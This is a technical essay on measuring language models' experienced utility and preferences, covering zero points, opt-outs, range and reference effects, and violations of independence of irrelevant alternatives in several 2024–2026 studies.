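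In *Do bots feel bad?*, a critique of this and two other studies, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) describes the team's main procedure. The team put transcripts of two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which experience "made you more happy / less sad". The transcripts covered more than 300 kinds of conversation, and the team ran similar comparisons with images and audio clips. They used a Thurstonian model to convert the answers into what the study calls experienced utility.

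The wording "more happy / less sad" lets a model answer in the same way whether both conversations were pleasant, both were unpleasant or there was one of each. Like all pairwise choices, the answers therefore don't determine a zero point, and a further measurement or assumption is needed to tell whether a utility is positive or negative. Williams mentions "a technique for locating an absolute zero point" without explaining it, and the project page gives signed scores without showing how they were calculated. Other data in the paper could help to locate the zero, including ratings, a button for ending conversations and comparisons of bundles of options, but each would require a different assumption.

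Much of the evidence that the team's measures agree doesn't help locate the zero point, because it consists of correlations, which don't depend on where a scale's zero is. In a separate test, the models rated single experiences from 1 to 7, and across 42 models these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities. The correlation was higher for larger and more capable models. These correlations would be the same if the zero were in the wrong place, and so would the correlation between a conversation's utility and the model's tendency to end it.

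The team also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, on twelve open-weight models. The probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This is fairly good evidence that information about preferences is present inside the models. But a probe trained to predict utilities learns whatever origin those utilities already have, so the result isn't independent evidence for the zero point.

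The published scores also don't show whether their zero is a neutral point or an average. The Center for AI Safety's project page lists scores for 18 kinds of conversation, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for attempted jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get round the model's safety training. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, the scores belong to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average is −0.005 and their standard deviation is 1.04, very close to the 0 and 1 that standardizing the 18 scores would produce, so zero may just be their average. But the match could be a coincidence, since the list is a selection and some kinds of conversation may have been more numerous than others.

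If the zero were only an average, the signs would depend on the mix of outcomes. Without the five lowest categories, the average of the rest would be 0.50, and tedious tasks would move from −0.33 to −0.83. Without the seven highest, the average would be −0.69, and tedious tasks would score +0.36. A true neutral point should not move in either case, so refitting on unbalanced subsets like these would be a good way to test any method for finding one.

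If the zero point were off by 0.4 in either direction, 12 of the 18 categories would keep their sign, including coding (+0.70), formatting data (+0.50) and users in crisis (−1.34). Legal and compliance tasks (+0.13) and writing bad news (−0.12) are too close to zero to be sure of their sign without a margin of error for the zero point.

The center also publishes an AI Wellbeing Index, the share of experiences in a fixed evaluation set that are not "confidently negative" for a model. Using the same set for every model makes comparisons much fairer, but the percentage itself still depends on the set's valence balance. If only jailbreaks were confidently negative for a model, it would score 80% on a set with 20% jailbreaks and 60% on a set with 40%.

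The center reports that larger models consistently score as less happy on this index than smaller ones from the same family. Part of this difference may arise because larger models give more coherent answers. If "confidently" refers to the uncertainty of the fitted utilities, more of a larger model's mildly negative experiences would lower its score, even if its average utilities were the same.

The rating scale has its own zero point, because the team labelled 4 "neither happy nor unhappy". One could check whether experiences with a utility near zero get ratings near 4. In the paper's experiments with images optimized to please a model, the average rating before the images were used was 5.3, according to the guide. By this standard the typical experience was already pleasant, though a chatbot trained to be cheerful might give such ratings whether or not its experiences were pleasant.

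Researchers who measure people's wellbeing have a similar problem. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects estimates of the neutral point on wellbeing scales, which may or may not be the midpoint. The choice of neutral point affects how charities value saving a life, because the benefit of t extra years at wellbeing level L, with neutral at N, is usually counted as t(L − N). For someone at 5 out of 10, an extra year is worth 5 points if neutral is 0, 3 points if it is 2, and nothing if it is 5.

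### Adding an opt-out

An opt-out lets a model choose neither outcome, or choose to leave things as they are. The simplest version pairs each outcome with the opt-out in a fresh prompt. If the model chooses the outcome in more than half of its answers, the outcome is better than opting out. This comparison requires no utility model and doesn't depend on the other outcomes in the pool, since none of them enters the prompt or the calculation.

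The pool of outcomes can affect the zero point again when researchers fit the opt-out together with everything else. In the earlier 60–80–50 case, adding c reversed the fitted order of a and b. If b is "no change", the fitted sign of a becomes the opposite of the model's answer when asked to compare a with "no change" directly. The reversal occurs because the fit gives "no change" a single utility for every comparison, and in this case no single utility holds against every outcome.

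Reading the sign of an outcome's utility from its direct comparison with no change avoids the problem but needs more answers for each outcome. If a model truly prefers an outcome to no change 60% of the time, a majority of 20 answers will favor no change about one time in eight. With 100 answers, the chance is below 2%.

Some researchers may prefer to add the opt-out to every existing pair, making menus of three. This takes fewer questions, but estimating the odds of choosing an outcome over the opt-out then requires assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If IIA fails, the zero point can move depending on which other outcome is on the menu.

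An opt-out can also set the zero of a scale in dollars. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses questions about the maximum amount to pay for an item x, and treats buying nothing as zero utility. At the maximum price v, buying and not buying are equally attractive, so U(x) − v = 0 and the item's utility is v. Suppose the answers are \$30 for a tent and \$20 for a lamp. A tent offered at \$25 is then worth \$5 more than buying nothing, and a lamp at \$12 is worth \$8 more. A second type of question asks how much the price of one offer would have to change to make two offers equally attractive. For these two offers, the answer should be that the lamp's price rises by \$3.

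The answers did not fit together in this way, as the paper's title indicates. Even if they had, the second type of question could not have confirmed the zero, because adding \$10 to the value of both items would leave the \$3 unchanged. The paper notes that its measurement model sets the zero at buying nothing, but the prompt never states this. The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same whichever item the buyer gets. If the value of money depended on the other offers in view, the zero would depend on them too.

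Ren and colleagues told models at the start of a conversation that they could end it at any point by calling a function. Models tended to call the function more often in conversations with lower experienced utility, although Williams notes that this relationship was much stronger for some models than for others.

Giving a model a button to end a conversation tests its behaviour more directly than asking whether it is happy, but the point at which it leaves is probably not neutral. Developers train chatbots to keep helping, so a model might leave only very bad conversations and stay in many that are mildly bad. Williams points out that the study had no equivalent option for pleasant conversations, such as a way to get more of them. With both options, researchers could at least place the neutral point between the experiences a model cuts short and those it prolongs.

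### Adding one more task

Another method is to have a model choose between a task and the same task followed by a second one. The second task seems to add value if the model prefers the longer sequence, and to subtract value if it prefers the shorter one. The implied zero point is nothing more happening after the first task.

Fitted utilities can use the same idea. Let $u_x$ and $u_y$ be the fitted utilities of two experiences, $u_{xy}$ the fitted utility of having both, and z the unknown neutral point on the same scale. If values measured from neutral add up, then $u_{xy} - z = (u_x - z) + (u_y - z)$, which gives

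$$z = u_x + u_y - u_{xy}$$

For example, if two experiences have utilities of 2.0 and 1.5 and the pair has 2.7, the neutral point z is 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. An experience at 0.5 would then be bad, even if the pool's mean is 0. Adding 5 to every fitted utility would also add 5 to z, so whether an experience counts as good or bad does not depend on the arbitrary origin.

Estimates of the neutral point based on pairs of experiences depend on whether values add up. A second good conversation may add less than the first, and a second bad one may subtract less. Suppose the value of a pair is k times the sum of its parts' values, all measured from neutral. If k is 0.8 and researchers assume it is 1, meaning that values simply add up, the estimated neutral point will be too high for pairs of good experiences and too low for pairs of bad ones.

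In the tap-water example, averaging this estimate over all pairs in the pleasant pool puts neutral 0.53 too high, so the outcome scores −1.03. Averaging over the unpleasant pool puts it 0.93 too low, so the same outcome scores +0.43. A fairly modest departure from addition is therefore enough to make the sign of the score depend on valence balance again.

At k = 0.5, the model's utility for a pair is the average of its parts, and the method fails completely because the formula puts the "neutral point" halfway between the two experiences. Averaging these points over all pairs gives exactly the pool mean. Valuing sequences by their average also distorts the simpler comparison of a longer sequence with a shorter one. A mildly pleasant task worth +1 would look bad when added to a task worth +3, because it lowers the average to +2, and good when added to a task worth −3, because it raises the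 average to −1.

Researchers can test for this with the utilities they already have. Rearranging the general case gives

$$u_{xy} = k(u_x + u_y) + (1 - 2k)z$$

Plotting the utility of each pair against the sum of its parts should therefore give a straight line with slope k, and the intercept divided by 1 − 2k gives the neutral point. Adding and averaging both produce a straight line, so a straight line alone does not distinguish them. A slope near 1 supports addition. With a slope near 0.5, the intercept is close to zero wherever the neutral point is, so the pairs contain almost no information about it. The slope may also differ between good and bad experiences, and fitting a single k would then make the estimated neutral point depend on the mix of good and bad again.

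According to Williams, Ren and colleagues' comparisons of bundles suggested that models' preferences have cardinal structure, meaning that both the order of the utilities and the sizes of the gaps between them carry information. But cardinal structure is compatible with averaging the utilities of a bundle's parts. To support a zero point, the comparisons have to show that these utilities add up, or at least how far they fall short of adding up.

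Sequences also bring practical problems. The longer option takes more text to describe, and a model might choose it because it involves doing more work for the user, or avoid it because it looks tiring. Adding neutral filler to the shorter option would help match the lengths, but researchers would first have to know that the filler is neutral.

### Valence, preference and value judgment

Locating the zero point exactly would not show what positive and negative utilities represent. In philosophy and psychology, valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. Ren and colleagues do not assume that language models are conscious. They write of "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning states that play the same part in thought and behaviour as pleasure and pain, whether or not anything is felt. Williams argues that the evidence does not establish even functional pleasure and pain.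 Coherent pairwise answers could also come from preferences, which guide choice without being pleasant or unpleasant, or from judgments about value, such as the belief that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000.

Valence, preference and value judgment each have their own zero, so the sign of a score depends on which one it measures. For valence, zero is a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. For a preference, it is indifference between an option and some alternative, and for a value judgment, it is an event that is neither good nor bad. Conversations with a user in crisis score −1.34 on the project page. A model could judge the user's situation to be terrible and still prefer helping to doing nothing, so the same conversation could be negative as a value judgment and positive as a preference.

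Williams interprets the button for ending conversations in a similar way. Models may learn which topics are inappropriate, then both leave such conversations and report that they were sad. The wording of the main question adds to the doubt. Asking which experience made a model "more happy / less sad" presupposes that it can be happy or sad, and may prompt it to play a character who is. Williams suggests changing the internal activity that the probes identified, while keeping the conversation the same, to see whether the model then ends the conversation. If it did, that would show that the state helps to cause the behaviour. Finding the level at which the state turns from good to bad would take a further experiment.

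There seems to be no published reply to Williams yet, but *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), which appeared shortly before, defends this kind of measurement against earlier sceptics such as Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. It proposes attributing functional welfare when several measures agree and the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For models fine-tuned to shift their welfare, it also considers whether they still differ from the original model when both receive the same conversation history. It cites Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a "pain direction" in the internal activity of 25 models. This direction responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work.

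These tests partly answer the objection, because a passing judgment about a transcript would be less likely to carry over into unrelated behaviour. They are better at showing that a state exists than at showing where it changes from positive to negative, since measures can always agree on which of two conversations is worse and still disagree about whether either is bad. A stricter test would compare the zero points by checking whether the experiences a model rates below 4 are also the ones it opts out of and the ones that lower the value of a sequence. It would run this check first in a mostly pleasant pool and then in a mostly unpleasant one.

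Evidence that reported feelings guide choices is also mixed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found no robust evidence that models' reports of affect explained their choices about gains and losses of money better than the utility of the money alone. The result covers only monetary choices, where feelings may add little to the explanation. It is still a reason not to read a negative utility as a report of displeasure when the utility was fitted only to choices.

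## Range and reference effects when the model sees other outcomes

Normalizing utilities or choosing a zero point changes only the researchers' numbers, but the language model's judgments can also change if other outcomes from the pool are in its context when it answers. People's ratings shift with context too, and psychologists have explained this by the range of things a person has in view and by a reference point.

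### Range, rank and reference point

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, treats a rating J as a compromise between two values. The range value R is how far the item lies along the scale from the worst item in view to the best. The frequency value F is the item's rank among the items in view.

$$J = wR + (1-w)F, \qquad R = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

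Here x is the item's underlying value, N is the number of items, and the worst item has rank 1. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is often near one half in experiments with people.

Suppose a rainy Saturday has an underlying value of 0. A mostly bad list also contains outcomes worth −10, −8, −7, −5 and 10, and a mostly good list also contains outcomes worth −10, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The rainy Saturday is halfway along the range in both lists, so R is 0.5. But it ranks fifth from the bottom of the six outcomes in the bad list, so F is 0.8, and second from the bottom in the good list, so F is 0.2. If w is 0.5, J is 0.65 in the bad list and 0.35 in the good one. On a scale from 1 to 7, those are ratings of 4.9 and 3.1, on opposite sides of the midpoint.

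In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people value an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference level, usually the status quo. Each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains, by a factor of about 2.25 in a well-known later estimate. The reference level can also come from other items. Rufus Pollock's notes, *theories of contextual judgement*, describe a theory in which people compare each stimulus with the average of earlier ones, so a higher average lowers their judgment of the current one.

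The theories make different predictions if a catastrophe worth −50 joins the mostly good list.

| Account | Rating of the rainy Saturday | Gap between the two best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Range-frequency, w = 0.5 | Rises from 3.1 to 4.5 | Shrinks from 0.9 to 0.6 points |
| Reference point at "no change" | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Reference point at the list's average | Turns from a loss into a gain | Shrinks slightly |

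The catastrophe lowers the list's average from 3.3 to −4.3, so range-frequency theory and an average-based reference point both predict a higher rating for the rainy Saturday. Adding a windfall as well, just good enough to keep the average at 3.3, would distinguish the two theories. Range-frequency theory would still predict smaller gaps between the old outcomes because the range would be much wider, while the average-based theory would predict no change.

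Under both theories, the outcomes within a single list keep their original order, and only the distances between their ratings change. The order can be wrong when researchers combine ratings from different lists, or when a model carries a value from one context into another.

### Rating sums of money alone and together

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, by Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg. They asked models how winning or losing a sum between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Nine chat models rated each sum in a fresh prompt. Two of them, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also did the task with their earlier questions and answers in the context, and again with all 40 outcomes in a single prompt. Each model completed each condition 30 times, with different random orders. In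 a second study, the same two models rated percentage changes in the price of a share they might own.

Marks and Vollberg fitted the curve rating = β × amount<sup>ρ</sup> separately to gains and losses. When ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. When ρ is near 0, the rating depends almost entirely on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. The table gives ρ for gains and then for losses.

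| Model and task | One at a time | Earlier answers in view | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, money | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, money | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, shares | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |

On the fitted curves, Kimi K2.5 rates a £1 win at 18 and a £10 win at 29 when it sees each alone. When it sees all the outcomes together, the £1 win falls to about 5 and the £10 win rises to about 42. The ratings changed even though the joint prompt told the model to treat each trial as "a separate, independent scenario".

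When models rate outcomes in isolation, zero behaves much like a reference point, since the sign of the outcome matters far more than its size. In eight of the nine chat models, the fitted rating of a £1 win was stronger than that of a £1 loss, which is the reverse of the asymmetry in prospect theory. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When the two models rated all the outcomes together, the asymmetry disappeared in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Kimi K2.5 rated losses of money slightly more strongly than gains.

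The paper's claim that range-frequency theory predicts straighter curves in a joint list is only partly right, because half of the sums were £2 or less. If rank counted as much as range, this crowding at the low end would bend the curve and give a £2 win a rating of about +16. Range alone predicts about +8, and Kimi K2.5's fitted rating is about +9. Its top rating, for a £12 win, is also close to 50, the end of the scale. Kimi K2.5 therefore seems to follow the range principle with little influence from rank.

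In 25 of its 30 joint runs on money, GPT-5 nano copied the amounts, rating a £12 win +12 and a £12 loss −12. Those ratings are perfectly linear but use only a quarter of the scale, so they aren't evidence of a range effect. An exponent near 1 can come from stretching the outcomes over the scale or from copying numbers from the prompt, but copying isn't possible with outcomes such as kayaks and elections.

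Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that the bounded scale is a further difficulty. A model that rates a small win at 40 has little room left for a large one, so the scale could produce the flat curves seen when the model rates each outcome in isolation. A visible list of outcomes could then lead the model to spread its ratings. They suggest repeating the task with a much wider or unlimited scale, and with endpoints tied to particular outcomes, but they haven't yet done so. They also note that a symmetric scale would not make gains feel stronger than losses. This argument addresses the asymmetry better than the flatness, which changed most reliably with context.

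Research on language models as judges gives some reason to think that the rating scale affects their scores. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the scores Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave to summaries were highly sensitive to the range of scores available. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models that rated one response at a time bunched their scores near the top of the scale. Responses preferred in an earlier comparison often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a 5-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in just 50.1% of cases.

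A joint prompt requires a list of numbers in a single reply, and that format alone might make ratings more even. The condition with earlier answers in view helps to rule out this explanation, because the model still gave one rating per prompt and the curves straightened part of the way on average. Runs differed widely, though, with some curves almost linear and others close to a step, perhaps because the model's first few ratings set a pattern for the rest.

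The history also changed Kimi K2.5's choices when Marks and Vollberg had the models choose between a gamble and a sure amount. In fresh prompts, Kimi K2.5 took the gamble 94.3% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 10.0% of the time when it had the lower. When the model could also see earlier questions and answers, those figures were 73.9% and 26.1%. GPT-5 nano's choices hardly changed. A utility fitted to Kimi K2.5's answers in a running conversation would therefore differ from one fitted to its answers in fresh prompts, even with the same outcomes and pairs.

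### Which part of the context matters

The predictions of range-frequency theory depend only on which items are in view, but a language model also reads the items in order and writes its answers one after another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how much each of these factors matters. They had small open-weight models judge 2,000 online comments for harm and 2,000 student answers for correctness, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. Moving the items to new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, while rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models, new batches changed 6–15% of the decisions.

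Small shifts in the underlying scores look large in these decisions because each decision was a yes-or-no verdict with a fixed cut-off, produced at temperature 0. Under Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a context that accounts for 1% of the variation in underlying scores flips 4.5% of decisions when the cut-off is at the median. The effect was small for easy judgments. When the models rated reviews from one to five stars, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of the decisions about whether a review was positive.

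To separate the causes, Xie and Alanwar changed the order of an item's neighbours, its position in the batch, and the neighbours themselves. Order accounted for 42–69% of the difference in underlying scores, the largest share. In a follow-up where each batch was judged in nine different orders, the neighbours' identity, averaged over orders and positions, accounted for 11–22%. Only this effect of identity resembles a range-frequency effect. But random batches of 25 tend to have a similar mix of items, so this design leaves little room for range and rank to vary. A batch of mostly terrible outcomes and a batch of mostly pleasant ones could differ much more.

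Chen and colleagues (2024), whom Xie and Alanwar cite, found a contrast effect in the predicted direction. Models judged the same target document less relevant when it followed relevant documents than when it followed irrelevant ones.

The model's own earlier answers are also part of its context. When Xie and Alanwar replaced a model's earlier verdicts in a batch with those from another batch but kept the texts the same, 7–23% of decisions changed. Replacing only the texts changed 9–26%. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave twelve models a conversation history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts and found that the next verdict shifted by about five percentage points on average. The shift was about twice as large, relative to its spread, for items on which the model had been uncertain, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. A running conversation therefore has the most effect on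 near-ties, which determine most of the distances in a utility fit.

### Values learned in one pair and used in another

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) shows how a value that depends on context can reverse a preference. The experiments used a bandit task, in which a player learns from experience which slot machines pay best. Eight machines came in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of \$15 and \$18, \$21 and \$24, \$27 and \$30, and \$33 and \$36. After 20 rounds, the models chose one machine from each of the 28 possible pairs. Every prompt listed the earlier payouts, so the models didn't have to remember them.

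GPT-4 Turbo had learned its original pairs almost perfectly. But when it chose between the \$18 machine, the better of one pair, and the \$21 machine, the worse of another, it picked the \$21 machine in only 17% of runs. It picked the higher-paying machine in 13% of runs for both \$24 against \$27 and \$30 against \$33. A larger difference in payouts mostly overcame the bias, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing the \$27 machine over the \$18 machine 80% of the time.

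The wording of the history had a strong effect. When each line stated how much more or less one machine had paid than the other, GPT-4 Turbo's share of better choices fell from 17% to 3%, and Llama 2 70B chose the \$33 machine over the \$18 machine in only 6 of 30 runs. GPT-4 Turbo made the better choice 87% of the time when each payout had its own line, without round numbers, and 97% of the time when it first had to estimate the payouts in dollars. Every prompt contained the information needed for a good choice, but these changes affected whether the model used it.

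Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, extended the work to five bandit tasks and four models, with 1,200 runs. Explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on the new pairings from 77.1% to 73.4%. They described the behaviour with a learning rule that mixes an absolute and a relative value:

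$$v = (1 - \omega)\, x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\, x_{\text{rel}}$$

The absolute value scales a payout to the range of all payouts seen so far, and the relative value scales it to the range of the current round. With two machines, the better payout in a round always has a relative value of 1 and the worse one 0, whether they differ by \$3 or \$30. The estimated weight on relative value, ω, was 0.13 with the neutral history and 0.26 with explicit comparisons, so absolute payouts still contributed most of the value. Gemma 7B, which wasn't trained as a chat assistant, also showed the bias, especially with explicit comparisons, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on chat training.

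These models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the re-pairing test on current ones. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports a related effect, in which negative rewards made models explore other options much more than formally equivalent positive rewards did. This would make sense if zero were a reference point, but the paper attributes it to expectations about reward scales that models acquire in training. The paper also warns that it had few repeated runs.

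### The comparator in a pairwise prompt

Range and reference effects can affect fitted utilities only through text the model reads. Asking about each pair in a fresh prompt therefore prevents the rest of the pool from widening the range or moving the reference point, but each outcome in the pair can still affect how the model judges the other.

It is harder to establish whether a comparator changes how a model values an outcome. In Marks and Vollberg's fresh-prompt choices, the curves for money were often much straighter than in the isolated ratings. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the exponent for gains was 0.03 in ratings and 0.97 in choices, although for Llama 3.1 70B it stayed at about 0.2. The models also showed little loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg note that a choice always includes something to compare with, so the contrast doesn't prove that feelings and choices draw on separate values.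 It also doesn't show that a model values an outcome differently depending on the comparator.

Some comparator effects would do little harm. Suppose the better outcome in any pair gets a fixed bonus of 0.4 nats, much like the relative part of the bandit rule, and outcomes a, b and c, from best to worst, have utilities 0.2 apart. The model would then choose a over b 65% of the time, b over c 65% of the time, and a over c 69% of the time. From the first two results, the Bradley-Terry model would predict 77% for the third. Yamasaki's method also fits the curve that converts utility gaps to probabilities, so it would match all three results with one utility per outcome.

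A single utility for each outcome cannot fit a model's choices when which of two outcomes does better depends on what they are compared with. In an invented example, a model compares a day off with a concert ticket and with a broken arm that comes with \$5,000 in compensation, and it compares \$200 with the same two outcomes.

| How often the model chooses | Over the ticket | Over the broken arm |
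|---|---|---|
| The day off | 60% | 45% |
| \$200 | 45% | 60% |

The best Bradley-Terry fit to these four pairs gives the day off and the \$200 the same utility and predicts 52.5% for every pair. In a larger pool, the day off would get the higher utility if most of the other outcomes were gifts, and the \$200 would if most were injuries, even though each prompt showed only two outcomes.

To test for this, researchers could choose many pairs of target outcomes and compare each target with a pleasant and an unpleasant comparator in fresh prompts. An asteroid would be useless as a comparator, since it loses every time. The unpleasant option needs compensation that makes it roughly as attractive as the targets. Writing L(x, k) for the log-odds of choosing x over k, with targets x and y and comparators k and m, the quantity of interest is

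$$D = [L(x,k) - L(y,k)] - [L(x,m) - L(y,m)]$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, both brackets equal the utility of x minus that of y, so D is zero, but in the example D is 1.21 nats. With n answers per pair and win rates near one half, the standard error of D is about 4/√n, which is 0.9 nats for 20 answers and 0.2 for 400. The usual 20 answers are therefore too few to distinguish even this large effect from chance in a single set of four pairs. Researchers with an open-weight model could avoid sampling error by reading the answer probabilities directly.

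They would also need to repeat the test with reworded questions and with the options in both orders, to get a baseline for arbitrary effects of the prompt. By chance, D would be positive about as often as negative. A real comparator effect should keep its sign when the same targets are paired with new comparators of the same two kinds.

Outcome-specific variances can also move D away from zero, but they cannot produce a cycle of preferences, so sets like the one in the table are the most informative. In that set, the model usually chooses the day off over the ticket, the ticket over the \$200, the \$200 over the broken arm, and the broken arm over the day off. No Thurstonian model can produce this cycle, although a random mixture of complete rankings could.

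## Tests that add an option to the menu

Researchers can test the influence of a menu directly by asking a model to choose between two options, adding a third, and checking whether the odds between the original two change. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires those odds to stay the same. Two studies from 2026 ran this test on a large scale, one with investments and the other with labels for short texts, and both found clear violations.

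### A third portfolio

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested twelve language models by adding a portfolio that was worse than the original two on both return and risk. A prompt might offer one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster also swapped the letters and averaged the results to cancel out any constant bias toward one letter.

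Their index is 2/(1 + e<sup>|D|</sup>), where D is the change in the log-odds of choosing one of the original two portfolios over the other. The index falls to 0.5 when the odds triple or drop to a third (|D| ≈ 1.1 nats), which would turn a 50–50 choice into 75–25.

The table gives each model's average index and the corresponding shift. A model's average shift is at least as large as the one listed, because the index falls less and less as a shift grows. The discussion below uses the last two columns.

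| Model | IIA index | Shift in nats | Shift in points of return | Position index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 | 0.797 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.10 | 2.8 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 0.008 |
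| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 0.269 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 | 0.836 |

The same models were very consistent when they chose between two portfolios. Eleven of them had the transitivity scores of 0.957 to 1.000 mentioned earlier, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857 according to the paper's table of results. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other, every model gave it the higher probability.

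Chance explains part of the low IIA scores for the GPT and Claude models. Buchanan and Foster could read the logits of the seven open-weight models exactly, but they had to estimate the GPT and Claude models' choice probabilities from repeated answers, 50 per menu in this test. Because the index uses the absolute value of D, any random error lowers it. With 50 answers per menu, a model that satisfied IIA exactly would score about 0.85 on average at even odds and about 0.75 at odds of 90–10. The GPT and Claude models scored between 0.30 and 0.59, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

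The index also depends on how decisive a model is. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function to each model's pairwise choices and estimated how many nats correspond to one unit of utility. A unit of utility is roughly one percentage point of expected return, so dividing a shift in nats by this estimate gives the change in return that would have had the same effect. By this measure, the third portfolio had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best index, than on Gemma 4, which has the worst. Llama's choices respond so weakly to returns that even a shift equivalent to 4.2 points hardly changes its odds. The shift in nats is the right measure for predicting choice probabilities, while the shift in points of return is better for judging how far a preference moved relative to the model's other preferences.

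A more decisive model may also be more sensitive to the menu than its decisiveness alone would explain. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have nearly the same attitude to risk, with scales of 1, 2 and 4 nats per unit of utility. The copies' IIA indices were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496, which correspond to shifts of 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11 nats. From the first copy to the third, the scale grew fourfold and the shift grew almost elevenfold.

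### Position bias and strength of preference

Buchanan and Foster also measured position bias by offering the models two identical portfolios. Their position index is 1 if both letters are equally likely and near 0 if one letter gets almost all the probability. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster state that the IIA and position scores are strongly correlated, citing Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B, which score badly on both. They suggest that sensitivity to position also makes the odds more likely to change when an option is added.

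The paper's own data only weakly support this link. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two indices is only 0.24, or 0.42 by rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has one of the strongest position biases and one of the best IIA scores, while Gemma 2 has a weak position bias and a poor IIA score. Rewriting the prompt as a compact list raised Ministral's position index from 0.088 to 0.725 but its IIA index only from 0.824 to 0.860.

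The training experiments are stronger evidence against the link. An earlier method of training Llama 3.1 8B toward a chosen attitude to risk almost eliminated the position bias, bringing the position index to 0.997, but the model's IIA index was 0.587, compared with 0.920 for the untrained model. The IIA index rose to 0.800 only when Buchanan and Foster used a broader training objective that also penalised changes in the odds caused by a third portfolio.

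A looser connection between position and menu effects is still plausible. Both could be easiest to see among close options without either causing the other. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a study of ten models that return probabilities for listed options, found that the order of the options matters most when a model is uncertain. The order effect grows with the number of options because models are uncertain more often when the list is longer.

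Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but its strength of preference is not, and that the instability appears only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. They have good evidence of this for the effect of an option's position. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the open-weight models never chose by position in 1,260 comparisons. Position decided 14% of the comparisons that traded return against risk, and 42% of those in which the fitted utilities were equal.

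The same arithmetic applies to adding a third option. When one portfolio was better on both counts, the log-odds in its favour averaged 6.1 nats. At that level, a shift of 1.1 nats against it would lower its share of the choices between the two from 99.8% to 99.3%. If the log-odds were only 0.5 nats, the same shift would lower its share from 62% to 35%, reversing the preference.

However, the evidence for a stable order comes mainly from menus of two. The IIA index ignores the sign of D, so it can't show whether a third portfolio strengthened a preference, weakened it or reversed it. Counting how often the added portfolio reversed the model's choice would directly test whether the order is stable.

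### A pre-registered test of a classifier

Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial "decision model". Jev receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The team fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in a pre-registration before making 299,463 calls to the model.

Jev had to classify texts, not express preferences, and every text had a correct label. It matched customers' messages to one of 77 banking requests or 150 everyday requests, or news stories to one of four topics. The team measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, and concentrated on 647 texts for which both labels had at least a 5% probability in a preliminary run.

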